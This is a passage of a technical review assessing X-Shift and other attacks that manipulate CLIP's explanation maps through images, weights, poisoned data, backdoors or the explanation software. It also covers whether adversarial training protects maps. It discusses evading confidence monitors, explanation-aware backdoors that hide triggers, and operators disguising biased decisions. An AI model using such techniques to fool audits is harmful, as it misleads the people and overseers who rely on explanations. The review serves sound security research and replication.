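To test transfer between encoders, Babadi and Karimipour prepared perturbations on each of the three encoders and applied them to all three. The table gives the overlaps they reported, converted to the share of top patches that stayed in the top k.

| Prepared on | Tested on ViT-L/14 | Tested on ViT-B/16 | Tested on ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
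| ViT-L/14 | 64% | 88% | 92% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81% | 61% | 83% |
| ViT-B/32 | 77% | 74% | 73% |

Perturbations prepared on ViT-B/32 shifted the explanation map of ViT-B/16 almost as much as that of ViT-B/32. Those prepared on ViT-L/14 had little effect on other models; on ViT-B/32, for example, they left 92% of the top patches in place, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Babadi and Karimipour describe the transfer as moderate but consistent, which fits the perturbations from ViT-B/32 better than those from ViT-L/14.

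Their summary of this experiment also differs from their table. They report overlaps of 0.44 to 0.47 when the attacked encoder is the one used to prepare the attack, and cosine similarities above 0.94 between the embeddings before and after the attack. In the table, the overlap for ViT-B/32 is 0.575, and the embedding similarity for ViT-B/16 is 0.763.

A more basic problem is that the X-Shift paper reports no results for random noise, which makes its weaker transfer results hard to interpret. Noise alone displaced most of the top pixels in the maps that Ghorbani and colleagues tested. Patches are much coarser than pixels, so noise would probably displace fewer of them, but it might still account for a loss of 8% or 12%.

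To test transfer between explanation methods, Babadi and Karimipour prepared perturbations against the patch-text similarity maps of ViT-B/16, then drew maps with RISE, Score-CAM and a gradient-based method they call GAE. Score-CAM uses the network's internal feature maps as masks and weights each one by the score its masked image receives. The paper includes examples of changed maps from all three image collections, but no measurements of how much they change.

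They included these methods only to see whether the attack transfers, and they take the maps' poor quality, even for clean images, as a sign that models like CLIP need their own explanation methods. But if a map is already unreliable, it is hard to tell whether a change in it is due to the attack. Testing CLIP Surgery and Grad-ECLIP, which were designed for CLIP, would have been more informative.

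Another study makes the RISE examples especially doubtful. *Quantifying Explanation Sensitivity in CLIP* (Calixto, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, used ViT-B/16 to compare nine explanation methods on 5,285 photographs before and after small perturbations. The two RISE maps of a photograph shared about 0.2% of their 100 hottest pixels at perturbation budgets from 4/255 to 32/255. A 224×224 image has 50,176 pixels, so two random selections of 100 would also share 0.2% on average.

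If the perturbation had caused the disagreement, a larger one should have changed the amount of disagreement, unless the smallest had already destroyed all agreement. More likely, RISE's random masks produced different maps each time. A test of X-Shift on RISE would therefore need to use the same masks for the clean and perturbed images, or run RISE repeatedly on the clean image to measure how much its maps vary without an attack.

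### How much of the prediction stays the same

X-Shift leaves CLIP's top category unchanged, however the probabilities are calculated. Babadi and Karimipour also make the stronger claim that the probabilities hardly change, so someone monitoring the model's predictions would not notice the attack. In their comparison with other attacks, the largest change X-Shift caused in any category's probability was 0.0003.

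This measure does not seem very sensitive. The other attacks changed the predicted category, yet the largest change in probability was only between 0.0014 and 0.0061. Probabilities computed in CLIP's usual way would normally change far more when the prediction flips. Babadi and Karimipour probably applied the softmax to the cosine similarities without first multiplying them by CLIP's factor of about 100.

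For example, suppose there are 80 texts, one for each object category in MS-COCO. The correct one has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the image and the other 79 have 0.20. An attack lowers the correct one to 0.19, so that it drops from first place to last. Without the factor, its probability before and after the attack is

$$\frac{e^{0.30}}{e^{0.30}+79\,e^{0.20}}\approx 0.0138,\qquad \frac{e^{0.19}}{e^{0.19}+79\,e^{0.20}}\approx 0.0124$$

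The change is about 0.0014, equal to the smallest change in the paper for an attack that flipped the prediction. With the factor, the similarities become 30, 20 and 19, and the probability falls from 0.996 to 0.005, a change of 0.99.

The change of 0.0003 under X-Shift could therefore hide a substantial loss of confidence. In the same example, if the correct text started at 0.25 instead of 0.30, a fall to 0.228 would change the unscaled probability by about 0.0003. CLIP's usual probability would fall from 65% to 17%, although the category would still rank first. A system that monitored confidence might well detect that drop. Babadi and Karimipour's figures don't show whether X-Shift caused changes of this kind, but recalculating the probabilities with the scaling factor would.

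X-Shift also moves the image embedding more than Babadi and Karimipour suggest when they say it preserves the global representation. The average cosine similarities between clean and attacked embeddings, 0.805 to 0.977, correspond to angles of 36 to 12 degrees. Ordinary attacks moved the embedding much further in their comparison, but with a far larger budget.

This movement makes the "honest report" objection harder to dismiss. A deletion test could answer it, but the paper's measures of success do not include one. The results show that the maps moved, but they are much weaker evidence that the new maps were false.

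Embedding shifts might also help a defender detect attacked images. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) reports that even imperceptible perturbations shift CLIP's embeddings, and that larger perturbation budgets produce larger shifts. A simple detector based on this shift performed reasonably well, but it relied on all attacks moving embeddings in a similar way, so the paper proposes comparing each image with a dictionary of related captions. X-Shift might escape such a detector because it is designed to preserve the image's relation to its original category. But Babadi and Karimipour's claim that it bypasses defences based on confidence or embeddings "entirely" should be tested against a detector.

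### Whether the explanation term moves the map

Babadi and Karimipour ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to find out what they contribute. They compared the full objective with a version that has only the explanation term and one that has only the prediction terms. They write that the prediction terms alone hardly change the map, which would show that the explanation term causes the shift.

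In their table, the map moved most when the objective had only the prediction terms. The overlap was then 0.7241, compared with 0.7857 for the full objective and 0.8182 for the explanation term alone, and a lower overlap means a larger shift. In the appendix, they misread the measure and describe the overlap of 0.8182 as the strongest shift of the three.

The text and the table also contradict each other on the probabilities. Babadi and Karimipour say that removing the prediction terms raises the largest change in probability from 0.00006 to 0.00054, but in the table the larger figure belongs to the version that has only those terms.

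Swapped row labels would explain both contradictions but would create another, because the version with only the explanation term would then be less similar to the attacker's text (0.2364) than the version that was not optimized to match it (0.2405). Only Babadi and Karimipour can say which figures are correct.

The differences may also be too small to matter. To four decimal places, the three overlaps match the values that keeping 42, 44 and 45 of 50 patches would give, which suggests that each comes from a single image. If so, the versions differ by at most three patches. The ablation cannot support the paper's conclusion that every term is necessary, because each reduced version omits more than one term.

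A perturbation can change the explanation map even if its objective has no explanation term. Calixto used a one-step perturbation that raises the image's similarity to the text describing it, which should normally preserve the prediction. With a budget of 4/255, the highest rank correlation between the maps before and after was 0.655, for Grad-ECLIP, compared with 0.77 to 0.84 for X-Shift at the same budget. A simple perturbation that doesn't target the map may therefore change it at least as much as X-Shift does.

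That comparison is only suggestive because Calixto ranked pixels, Babadi and Karimipour ranked patches, and they used different images and explanation methods. Calixto's correlations also hardly depended on the size of the perturbation. For Grad-ECLIP, the correlation fell only from 0.655 to 0.615 when the perturbation budget became eight times larger. Something else in the procedure could therefore have caused part of the disagreement, and Calixto reports no test with an unaltered copy of the image that would rule this out.

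### The comparison with ordinary attacks

Babadi and Karimipour compared X-Shift with two standard attacks on predictions, projected gradient descent (PGD) and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one large step instead of PGD's many small ones. They used targeted and untargeted versions of each. Both attacks had a budget of 128/255, compared with 4/255 for X-Shift.

| Attack | Budget | Top patches kept, ViT-L/14 | Top patches kept, ViT-B/32 | Prediction |
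|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, targeted | 128/255 | 31% | 56% | Changed |
| FGSM, untargeted | 128/255 | 33% | 11% | Changed |
| PGD, targeted | 128/255 | 27% | 22% | Changed |
| PGD, untargeted | 128/255 | 31% | 11% | Changed |
| X-Shift | 4/255 | 37% | 67% | Kept |

All four ordinary attacks moved the maps further than X-Shift did on both encoders. They also changed the prediction, as they were designed to. The comparison therefore doesn't support the claim that ordinary attacks fail to shift explanations. They may fail to move the heat where the attacker wants it, but the comparison doesn't measure where the heat went.

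X-Shift's result on ViT-L/14 is still impressive. It displaced almost as many top patches as the other attacks with a budget 32 times smaller, and it kept the prediction. The overlaps correspond to 18 of 49 top patches remaining after X-Shift and between 13 and 16 after the others. On ViT-B/32, 6 of 9 remained after X-Shift, but only one or two after three of the four ordinary attacks, which is about what two unrelated maps would share. Each encoder's figures appear to come from a single photograph, one of an airplane and one of a cat, so they don't show how often such results occur.

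Babadi and Karimipour chose the larger budget to give the ordinary attacks the best chance of success. But 128/255 allows each pixel value to change by half its full range, far more than attacks on CLIP need. Yu and colleagues had already made CLIP misclassify nearly every image with a budget of 1/255. An ordinary attack with a small budget would probably change both the embedding and the map less. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the attacker's aim from the effect of the perturbation's size.

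From these results, Babadi and Karimipour conclude that attacks on predictions and attacks on explanations exploit separate weaknesses, which they call "orthogonal threat surfaces". *Stabilizing Cross-Modal Bidirectional Attribution* (2026) suggests considerable overlap. In it, Feng, Wu and colleagues found that attacks on CLIP's prediction also shift its explanation maps. Their maps are much like Grad-ECLIP's but keep negative contributions as well as positive ones. Changing only the image also altered which words appeared to matter. They suspect that the altered score changes the gradients, which then change the weights given to the words.

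Those maps are computed from the score and its gradients, so changes in them may accurately reflect a changed decision. They still show that an attacker can change a map without targeting it. X-Shift changes the map while keeping the predicted category the same, which makes it a different threat from an attack that causes visible mistakes.

### What a replication would need to test

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of X-Shift or code for it. Based on the existing evidence, small perturbations can probably rearrange part of CLIP's patch-text similarity map without changing the predicted category. The evidence does not show how often the change would be large enough to mislead a person, whether the attacker controls which regions the map highlights, or whether the new map is false.

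The most useful addition would be to test three other perturbations on the same images with the same budget of 4/255: random noise, an ordinary attack on the prediction, and a perturbation that raises the score of the correct category, as in Calixto's experiment. If noise left 90% of the top patches in place and X-Shift left 62%, X-Shift would clearly have an effect beyond that of noise. If the perturbation that raises the score also left about 62%, the explanation term would have added little to the size of the shift, though it might still control the direction.

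A replication should use enough images to report how much the results vary, draw every map for the category that CLIP predicted, and calculate probabilities with CLIP's scaling factor of 100. It should also state the share of attacked images that kept their category, because an attack that keeps the category on nearly every image is a greater concern than one that works on selected photographs.

Newer explanation methods would be a harder test of transfer. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2026) introduces a method that groups patches with similar embeddings, masks each group and records how much CLIP's prediction changes, and it reports large improvements on tests of faithfulness. X-Shift alters patch embeddings, so it might change how the method groups the patches. But each group's importance comes from CLIP's predictions, so the heat would move from a cat to the ground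 under it only if the prediction depended more on the ground, or if the method grouped some of the cat's patches with the ground's.

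## Other attacks on explanations and how far they reach CLIP

X-Shift changes the image, while other attacks manipulate explanations by changing the model's weights, its training data or the software that generates the explanations. Researchers have tried two of these other attacks on systems that contain a CLIP image encoder, but neither study measured how much CLIP's explanation maps changed. The remaining attacks appear to exist only for other models. Whether they would work on CLIP depends on the attacker's access to the model, which is unusually good for CLIP, and on whose copy the victim runs.

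### Attacks through the image

*Black-Box Attacks on Image Activity Prediction and Its Natural Language Explanations* (Baia, Poggioni and Cavallaro, 2023) attacks NLX-GPT, which uses CLIP's image encoder to process a photograph and a small language model to name the activity in it and write a sentence justifying the answer. The attacks recolour or filter the photograph and need access only to the model's outputs.

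Baia and colleagues tested prediction-preserving and explanation-preserving attacks on 1,829 photographs whose activity NLX-GPT had named correctly. The best prediction-preserving attack succeeded on 77.5% of them, and the best explanation-preserving attack on 64.6%. When the attacks also had to keep the photographs structurally similar to the originals, the best rates fell to 51.8% and 47.6%.

These rates depend on the threshold for counting two sentences as different. Baia and colleagues scored the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1 and set the threshold at 0.85, after eleven people had rated a sample of pairs. The raters judged pairs just below the threshold "somehow similar", so some successful attacks may have changed the wording only slightly.

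Another result suggests that the written reasons were only loosely tied to the answers to begin with. When Baia and colleagues attacked only the activity, about a third of the photographs whose activity changed kept a similar explanation. Some of those explanations may have fitted both activities, since a man with a backpack on a bridge could be hiking or commuting.

The study shows that an attacker without access to the weights can cause a mismatch between a CLIP-based system's answer and its stated reason. It is weak evidence about explanation maps because the language model wrote the explanations, and the attacks did not constrain the maps that NLX-GPT also produces.

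Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *VIP*, used an attack on image encoders to let the owner of a photograph hide a region, such as a face, from models that answer questions about images. The attack reduces how much the encoder draws on the patches in that region. It requires gradients from the image encoder but no access to the language model behind it.

The method was tested on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a marked object that the models had detected before the attack. With no limit on the change to any one pixel, LLaVA, which uses CLIP's image encoder, detected the object in only 1.7% of the photographs after the attack. The rates were 6.1% for BLIP-2 and 10.5% for InstructBLIP, both of which use a variant of CLIP called EVA-CLIP. When the change to each pixel was limited to 20/255, BLIP-2 still detected 30.8% of the objects and InstructBLIP 39.6%.

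In examples from LLaVA, attention maps also shifted away from the hidden object. But VIP changes the model's answers, so it is not a prediction-preserving attack. It also changes the encoder's features much more than X-Shift appears to. The average cosine similarity between LLaVA's image features before and after the attack was 0.48, partly because the hidden objects covered 62% of the photograph on average.

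If the encoder no longer uses a region, a map that shows no heat there is correct. VIP may therefore leave explanation integrity intact while still misleading someone who assumes a cold region is empty. Unlike the X-Shift results, the VIP results are good evidence that an attacker can choose the region, because the chosen object disappeared from the model's answers in nearly every photograph.

A-SAGE, an attack on vision transformers introduced in *Manipulating the Mind's Eye* (Zheng, Li and Liu, 2026), is more ambitious. It is designed to cause a wrong prediction and also produce an explanation map that supports it. It spreads out the model's attention, lowers the heat on the patches that mattered most in the clean image and raises the heat elsewhere. The attacker prepares the image using a model whose weights they have, then submits it to other models.

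The tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Images prepared on one transformer, CaiT-S, caused wrong predictions 79.4% of the time on ViT-B/16 and 49.7% of the time on ResNet-50, an older type of network without attention. Images prepared on ViT-B/16 transferred less well, with success rates of 37.5% to 51.0% on seven other transformers.

Those figures count only wrong predictions. Zheng and colleagues measured how much the maps changed on the models they used to prepare the attack, and found a cosine similarity of about zero between the clean and attacked maps. They use examples to support their claim that the misleading map also transfers to other models. In one example, ViT-B/16, which they used to prepare the image, labels an espresso as eggnog, and its map highlights the froth. Two other transformers give different wrong labels, and Zheng and colleagues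 consider the map plausible for at least one of them.

The attack probably did not fabricate the eggnog explanation. Its objective does not refer to eggnog or any other specific wrong category, so it does not push the heat towards features that would support one. The model may have come to rely on the froth, in which case the map is accurate. Zheng and colleagues describe the explanation method as highly faithful. The attack also calculates its maps for the true category, whereas someone checking the answer "eggnog" would look at the map for eggnog.

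*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) introduced a prediction-preserving attack that needs even less access, because the attacker sees only the model's predictions and explanation maps. The attack blends into the image faint traces of another photograph from the category that the model ranks second. If the model ranks "cat" second for a photograph of a dog, for example, the attack adds traces of a cat.

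They tested it on ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16 with images from 500 ImageNet categories and included random noise for comparison. They measured the effect by adding up the changes in heat across the map and dividing by the original map's total heat. The table gives the results when the attack used a tenth of the available features at a blending strength of 6%.

| Explanation method | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | ViT-B/16, attack | ViT-B/16, noise |
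|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradients | 61% | 52% | 75% | 41% |
| Integrated gradients | 58% | 54% | 62% | 25% |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 53% | 50% | 109% | 56% |

On ResNet-18, the attack changed the maps only slightly more than noise did. With fewer features, noise sometimes changed them more. On ViT-B/16, the attack had about twice the effect of noise, though this may be partly because it altered the images more. The model's confidence in the original category changed by only 2 to 3 percentage points on average. The tables do not include the share of images that kept their category.

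The percentages are also a poor guide to whether the highlighted regions moved. Doubling every value in a map would count as a 100% change, but the map would look the same after rescaling.

Neither A-SAGE nor the attack by Pesce and colleagues seems to have been tested on CLIP in published work. The part of A-SAGE that changes the prediction would very probably work on CLIP, since ordinary attacks make CLIP misclassify nearly every image with a much smaller budget. An attacker could prepare the image directly on CLIP's public weights, so the attack would not have to transfer between models. It is less certain that the attacker could also control the explanation map for the wrong category.

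The black-box attack would work on CLIP only if a product showed its users a map with each prediction and CLIP's maps reacted to the added traces as ViT-B/16's did. CLIP has an encoder with the same layout, but it was trained differently, and patch-text similarity maps do not use gradients, unlike all three methods in the table.

### Attacks through the weights

An attacker who can change a model's weights can manipulate its explanation maps for every image without altering the images. Noppel and Wressnegger describe two conditions for escaping notice. The manipulated model may have to be nearly as accurate as the original or, under the stricter condition, give the same prediction as the original on almost every input, including those the original gets wrong.

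Heo, Joo and Moon demonstrated this kind of attack on image classifiers in 2019. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) summarises the two versions. Active fooling makes the maps for one category resemble those for another. Passive fooling makes the model produce a meaningless map whatever the image shows.

Piland and colleagues trace the weakness of one popular method, GradCAM, to a mismatch with the prediction. GradCAM explains the raw score y_c of a single category. The probability depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount a to all of them changes nothing:

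$$\frac{e^{y_c+a}}{\sum_j e^{y_j+a}}=\frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

The amount a can vary from image to image. If it depends on the border pixels, the gradient of y_c + a also depends on them, and GradCAM highlights the border. These pixels affect the raw score but not the prediction.

To test the weakness, Piland and colleagues trained networks so that their explanation maps highlighted the edges of the image. These networks had an average accuracy score of 0.977 on a task with seven categories of iris images, such as real eyes, printouts and patterned contact lenses. Networks trained with regions that people had marked as important scored 0.972, so the misleading maps did not make the predictions worse.

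Piland and colleagues also fine-tuned four convolutional ImageNet networks in the same way, which took about five hours per network on one graphics processor. The GradCAM maps changed for all four, with a mean squared difference of 0.10 to 0.25 on map values between 0 and 1. This experiment is weaker evidence of a prediction-preserving attack because they report no accuracy after the fine-tuning. They also compare the manipulated networks with the originals, so fine-tuning itself could have caused some of the change.

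Neither Heo's attack nor this one appears to have a published test on CLIP, but the mismatch exists there too. Grad-ECLIP explains a single image-text score, while zero-shot classification depends on differences between scores. If the image embedding moves by v, all K category scores change equally only when

$$v\cdot(t_j-t_k)=0\quad\text{for every pair of categories } j,k$$

where the embeddings have length 1. This amounts to at most K − 1 independent equations, plus a condition that keeps the length of the image embedding fixed. With 80 categories, an embedding of 512 numbers leaves plenty of room. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, an exactly equal change is probably impossible, and the attacker would have to settle for an approximate one.

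CLIP users can also choose new categories at any time, so the attacker cannot know in advance which scores have to change together. Image search poses a further problem because it ranks images by their raw scores for one text, and a change that differs between images could alter the ranking.

Patch-text similarity maps are an easier target for the attacker, because a manipulated model could keep its image embeddings and still produce different final patch outputs. The network processes the patches and the class token with the same weights, so fine-tuning would have to change the patch outputs while preserving the class token's output. This seems feasible but needs to be tested.

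A backdoor can make such a manipulation harder to notice. In the explanation-aware backdoors that Noppel describes, the model gives correct predictions and ordinary explanations until a trigger appears in the image. It then produces the prediction and explanation that the attacker chose. An explanation map may expose a normal backdoor by highlighting the trigger, but an explanation-aware backdoor can hide that evidence.

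Noppel evaluates prediction-preserving, explanation-preserving and dual versions of the attack. His case studies include Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, and a defence that relies on explanations. There seems to be no published version for CLIP. CLIP can learn ordinary backdoors, so the remaining question is whether an attacker can also control the explanation map when the trigger is present.

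For any of these attacks to reach people who use CLIP, several things would have to be true:

- The victim would have to run the attacker's copy. Someone who downloads the original weights from OpenAI is safe from a manipulated version published elsewhere, but many developers use versions that others have fine-tuned.
- The copy would have to pass ordinary tests. Because any text can serve as a category, a tester can try categories the attacker did not anticipate. Keeping all the image embeddings close to the originals would be the attacker's safest course.
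- The manipulation would have to survive further training. Some developers leave the encoder unchanged, as the makers of NLX-GPT did, and it would then survive intact.
- It would have to affect the explanation method the victim uses. A model manipulated to mislead GradCAM, for example, might still give a normal map under RISE.

Fine-tuning with a defence such as CleanCLIP might remove the false prediction but leave the false explanation map, because its loss does not directly correct the final patch outputs. It could still disrupt the manipulation by changing the shared weights.

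A model can also acquire misleading maps by accident. Some developers penalize a model during training when its explanation differs from a reference, hoping to make it ignore irrelevant features. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that this resembles an attack that alters the model's weights, and ask whether the model changes what it relies on or only learns to produce the desired explanation.

TGA-ZSR and SAFT, which fine-tune CLIP, both include maps in their training losses. If a model can satisfy the penalty by changing only its patch outputs, its maps may look better without becoming more faithful. Deletion tests before and after fine-tuning would help show whether the maps had become more faithful or only looked better.

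### Attacks through the training data alone

An attacker who can only contribute training examples has much less control, because they cannot add an explanation term to the training loss and have to rely on the victim's ordinary training to produce the false map.

In 2024, Noppel and Wressnegger called the relevance of this threat an open question because it was unclear how to carry out such an attack by changing only images or labels. They mention surrounding the targeted examples with poisoned ones as a possible way to alter the targets' explanations, but consider this a lot of effort for an attack on only a few examples.

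Composite attacks, which Noppel presented in 2026, control the prediction and the explanation separately. Poisoned data plants a backdoor that controls the prediction, and the attacker later adds a perturbation to each image to control its explanation. These attacks therefore do not show that poisoned data can produce a false explanation without such a perturbation.

Carlini and Terzis demonstrated backdoors on CLIP, and X-Shift demonstrated perturbations, but apparently nobody has combined the two. For a combined attack to work, the trigger would have to keep its effect after the image is perturbed, and the perturbation would have to suit the poisoned model. The second requirement would be easier to meet if the victim released the trained weights, because the attacker could then prepare images on that model.

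CLIP's training loss does not use the final patch outputs, so an attack through poisoned training pairs alone could change a patch-text similarity map only indirectly, through the shared weights or the text embedding.

An attacker might be able to manipulate CLIP's explanation maps through the text embedding, which ordinary image classifiers lack. If the attacker paired enough training captions containing "dog" with photographs of empty lawns, the embedding for "dog" might move towards grass. The map for "dog" could then highlight the lawn more strongly, even if the model still classified dogs correctly. However, the dog score would probably also come to depend on grass, so the map would be at least partly right.

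### Attacks through the explanation tool

The strongest attacker controls the whole system, including the software that produces the explanations. This attacker is often the company that operates the system. Noppel and Wressnegger consider this threat especially important for explanations because an operator may want to hide that its decisions are biased, whether or not it introduced the bias deliberately.

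In a well-known attack published in 2020, Slack and colleagues used classifiers that mislead the explanation methods LIME and SHAP, as Baia and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. LIME alters parts of an input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. SHAP uses a method from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the input's features, and common versions also query the model with altered inputs.

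If a dishonest operator's system can recognise those queries as altered inputs, it can answer them with a harmless model and use the biased model for real inputs. The explanation will then describe the harmless model. An operator who also controls the explanation software does not need this trick and can resort to fairwashing instead.

No published work seems to test Slack's attack on CLIP, but RISE is vulnerable in the same way because it submits thousands of masked copies of an image. These copies look unlike ordinary photographs, so they would probably be easy to recognise. Suppose a company chooses photographs of job applicants with a modified CLIP model that favours one group. It could send the masked copies to the original CLIP instead and show the applicants a map that hides the preference.

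This would work only if the applicants had to go through the company's system. Someone with their own copy of the modified model could run RISE on it directly, and the company could not substitute another model. CLIP's weights are public, which helps users here as well as attackers. If a company claims to use an unmodified released version, an outsider can run that version on the same images and compare the scores and maps with the company's. The check fails if the company has fine-tuned the model and keeps the new weights private.

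## Whether training for robust predictions protects the maps

Adversarial training is the usual way to make CLIP's predictions robust. If it also made explanation maps hard to manipulate, a developer who already uses an encoder from TeCoA or FARE would need no separate defence for the maps. The argument that it does runs as follows:

1. Adversarial training makes a model's scores change less when an image changes slightly, so it flattens the model.
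2. A flatter model has steadier gradients, and therefore steadier maps.
3. An attacker with a small budget therefore cannot move the maps of an adversarially trained model very far.

Adversarial training flattens models in one sense, but that kind of flatness does not guarantee steady explanation maps. The flatness argument also does not apply to the maps that X-Shift attacks, because those are patch-text similarity maps, which contain no gradients. Adversarial training could still steady the maps for other reasons, and the best experiment on the question, which used a small image classifier, supports that conclusion.

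### Slope and curvature

A model has a low slope if its score changes slowly as the pixels change, and low curvature if its gradient stays nearly the same from one image to the next. Adversarial training acts most directly on the slope. To first order, the most that an attacker with budget ε can add to a score g is

$$\max_{\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\nabla g(x)\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

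A model that withstands such attacks should therefore have a small sum of absolute gradient entries. Penalizing such a sum tends to push many of its entries to zero, which would explain why adversarially trained classifiers have sparse gradient maps that highlight few pixels.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a version of this for two-layer networks that choose between two categories. They analyse a training objective that closely resembles adversarial training. As the data and the network grow and the budget shrinks at suitable rates, training approaches one of the most accurate classifiers possible, and among those it selects one that minimises

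$$\int\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_1\,\mu(x)\,dx+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

The first term is the average slope over the data, whose density is μ. The second term grows with the size of the weights the network needs. The theorem explains sparsity but does not limit how far an attacker could turn the gradient at a particular image.

That turn is what matters for a map, because software usually rescales maps before displaying them. If a perturbation adds a change Δ at right angles to the gradient, the gradient turns by an angle θ with

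$$\tan\theta=\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert}$$

Suppose the gradient has length 1 and a perturbation adds a change of 0.2, which turns it by 11 degrees. If adversarial training shortens the gradient to 0.2 and reduces the change to 0.1, the same perturbation turns the gradient by 27 degrees. Training makes the rescaled map more stable only if it reduces the change in the gradient by a larger proportion than it reduces the gradient itself.

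A steady score does not ensure a steady gradient. For example, adding 0.0001 sin(1000x) to a score changes the score by at most 0.0001 but changes its slope by up to 0.1.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) derive a bound that relates curvature to saliency maps, but only for a model that is a function of one weighted sum of the pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues considered the same simple model. In that model, rescaling removes every change in the map except a possible change of sign. Experiments are needed to determine whether adversarial training makes the maps of real networks more stable.

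### Map quality on clean images

The most favourable results for CLIP come from images that nobody has attacked. Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder for two epochs on ImageNet photographs, without captions or labels. Their objective resembles FARE's:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\max_\delta\;\tfrac12\big\lVert\mathbb{E}_z[\varphi_\theta(x+z+\delta)]-\varphi_0(x)\big\rVert^2-h(\delta)$$

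Here z is random noise with standard deviation σ, φ₀ is the original encoder, and h is a penalty on the perturbation (not a map) that becomes infinite when the perturbation exceeds the budget. For small perturbations, the inner maximisation works like a penalty on the score's gradient. Gong and colleagues wanted sparse maps, so they chose h to make this gradient penalty roughly proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

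A theorem in the paper limits the relative error of this approximation to 5/(2μσ²), where μ measures how strongly h curves. In the main experiments, μ is 0.25 and σ is 1/255, so the limit is about 650,000. This is too large to show that the approximation is good, although it may be.

Fine-tuning improved the maps. On 12,419 photographs with outlined objects, the hottest point of a simple gradient map fell on the named object 25.8% of the time before fine-tuning and 71.2% afterwards. The rate rose from 51.0% to 74.0% for GradCAM, but only from 86.6% to 87.4% for Grad-ECLIP. From these figures, fine-tuning seems to mainly help methods that work poorly on ordinary CLIP, although Gong and colleagues describe the benefit as independent of the explanation method.

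They also deleted the highlighted pixels from every image, trained new networks on what was left and measured their accuracy. Accuracy fell faster when the maps came from the fine-tuned encoder, so those maps more accurately marked the pixels that carry information about the category. Because this test measures the accuracy of new networks, it is weaker evidence that the fine-tuned encoder itself relies on those pixels.

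With the larger ViT-L/14 and a training budget of 4/255, the fine-tuning lowered average zero-shot accuracy on clean images from 73.0% to 61.0% and raised accuracy under attack at the same budget from 0% to 33.1%. A training budget of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy only to 70.1%, and Gong and colleagues report that it still improved the maps substantially.

Their main experiments do not test attacks on the maps. Maps can highlight the object more often in ordinary photographs and still be just as easy to manipulate in images an attacker has prepared. Such maps may be more useful to an attacker, because people believe them more readily. In a study by Bhusal and colleagues, 65 graduate students rated their trust in a classification, given its map, at 3.08 out of 5 for adversarially trained networks and 2.02 for ordinary ones.

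### Steadiness under random noise

Bhusal and colleagues came closer to testing resistance, although they used random noise instead of an attacker. On each of three image collections, they trained one convolutional network normally, one adversarially, and one adversarially with an extra block that blurs the network's internal feature maps. They then compared the explanation maps for 1,000 test images per collection that all three networks classified correctly.

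Noise that left the prediction unchanged altered the maps of adversarially trained networks less than those of ordinary networks. But the adversarially trained networks did worse on relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the network's outputs (lower is better). The table gives the results for simple gradient maps. Sparsity is measured by the Gini index, which is 0 when every pixel has the same heat and approaches 1 when a few pixels have all of it.

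| Collection | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST (clothing) | Sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Relative output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet categories) | Sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Relative output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

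Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can leave maps sharp but brittle, fluctuating even when the outputs hardly change. A less worrying explanation is that adversarial training steadies the outputs, which alone worsens the ratio of map change to output change. If a map changes by 10% while the outputs change by 0.5, the ratio is 0.2. If training reduces these changes to 6% and 0.2, the ratio rises to 0.3, although the map has become steadier. The results under noise are consistent with this explanation.

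The ratio does matter for an attacker who has to keep the scores almost constant, for example because the victim monitors confidence. The higher the ratio, the further this attacker can move the map for the same small change in the scores. An attacker who only has to keep the top category can let the scores drift, so the absolute change in the map is a better guide to that attack.

The blurring block undid more than half of the deterioration on FMNIST and ImageNette but almost none of it on CIFAR-10. It kept nearly all of the sparsity. Bhusal and colleagues leave transformers and vision-language models to future work, so none of these figures come from a network like CLIP's image encoder.

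### What robust fine-tuning changes inside CLIP

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, looked for the layers that make a FARE encoder robust. They replaced the layers of standard CLIP with FARE's, starting from the input, and ran AutoAttack at 4/255 on photographs in 256 categories. Replacing only the layer that turns patches into vectors raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 55.0%. Replacing the first attention step as well raised it to 80.7%, and the remaining layers added little.

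The new first layer works as a filter that strengthens broad shapes and weakens fine patterns, which usually contain much of an attacker's perturbation. It acts on every patch before the class token draws on any of them, so it should also weaken many perturbations aimed at a patch-text similarity map. This seems a better reason than the curvature argument to expect some protection for those maps.

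It is hard to predict how much robust training protects the maps. An attacker who knows the encoder can build a perturbation from broader patterns that pass through the filter. FARE also leaves the attacker many directions that preserve the embedding, and its loss does not constrain the final patch outputs.

In FARE's first attention step, the class token now attends to blank areas such as white backgrounds, and the step produces almost the same output whatever the image shows. Nie and colleagues compared its output for a plain white image with its outputs for 500 random images and found an average cosine similarity of 0.95, against 0.37 in standard CLIP.

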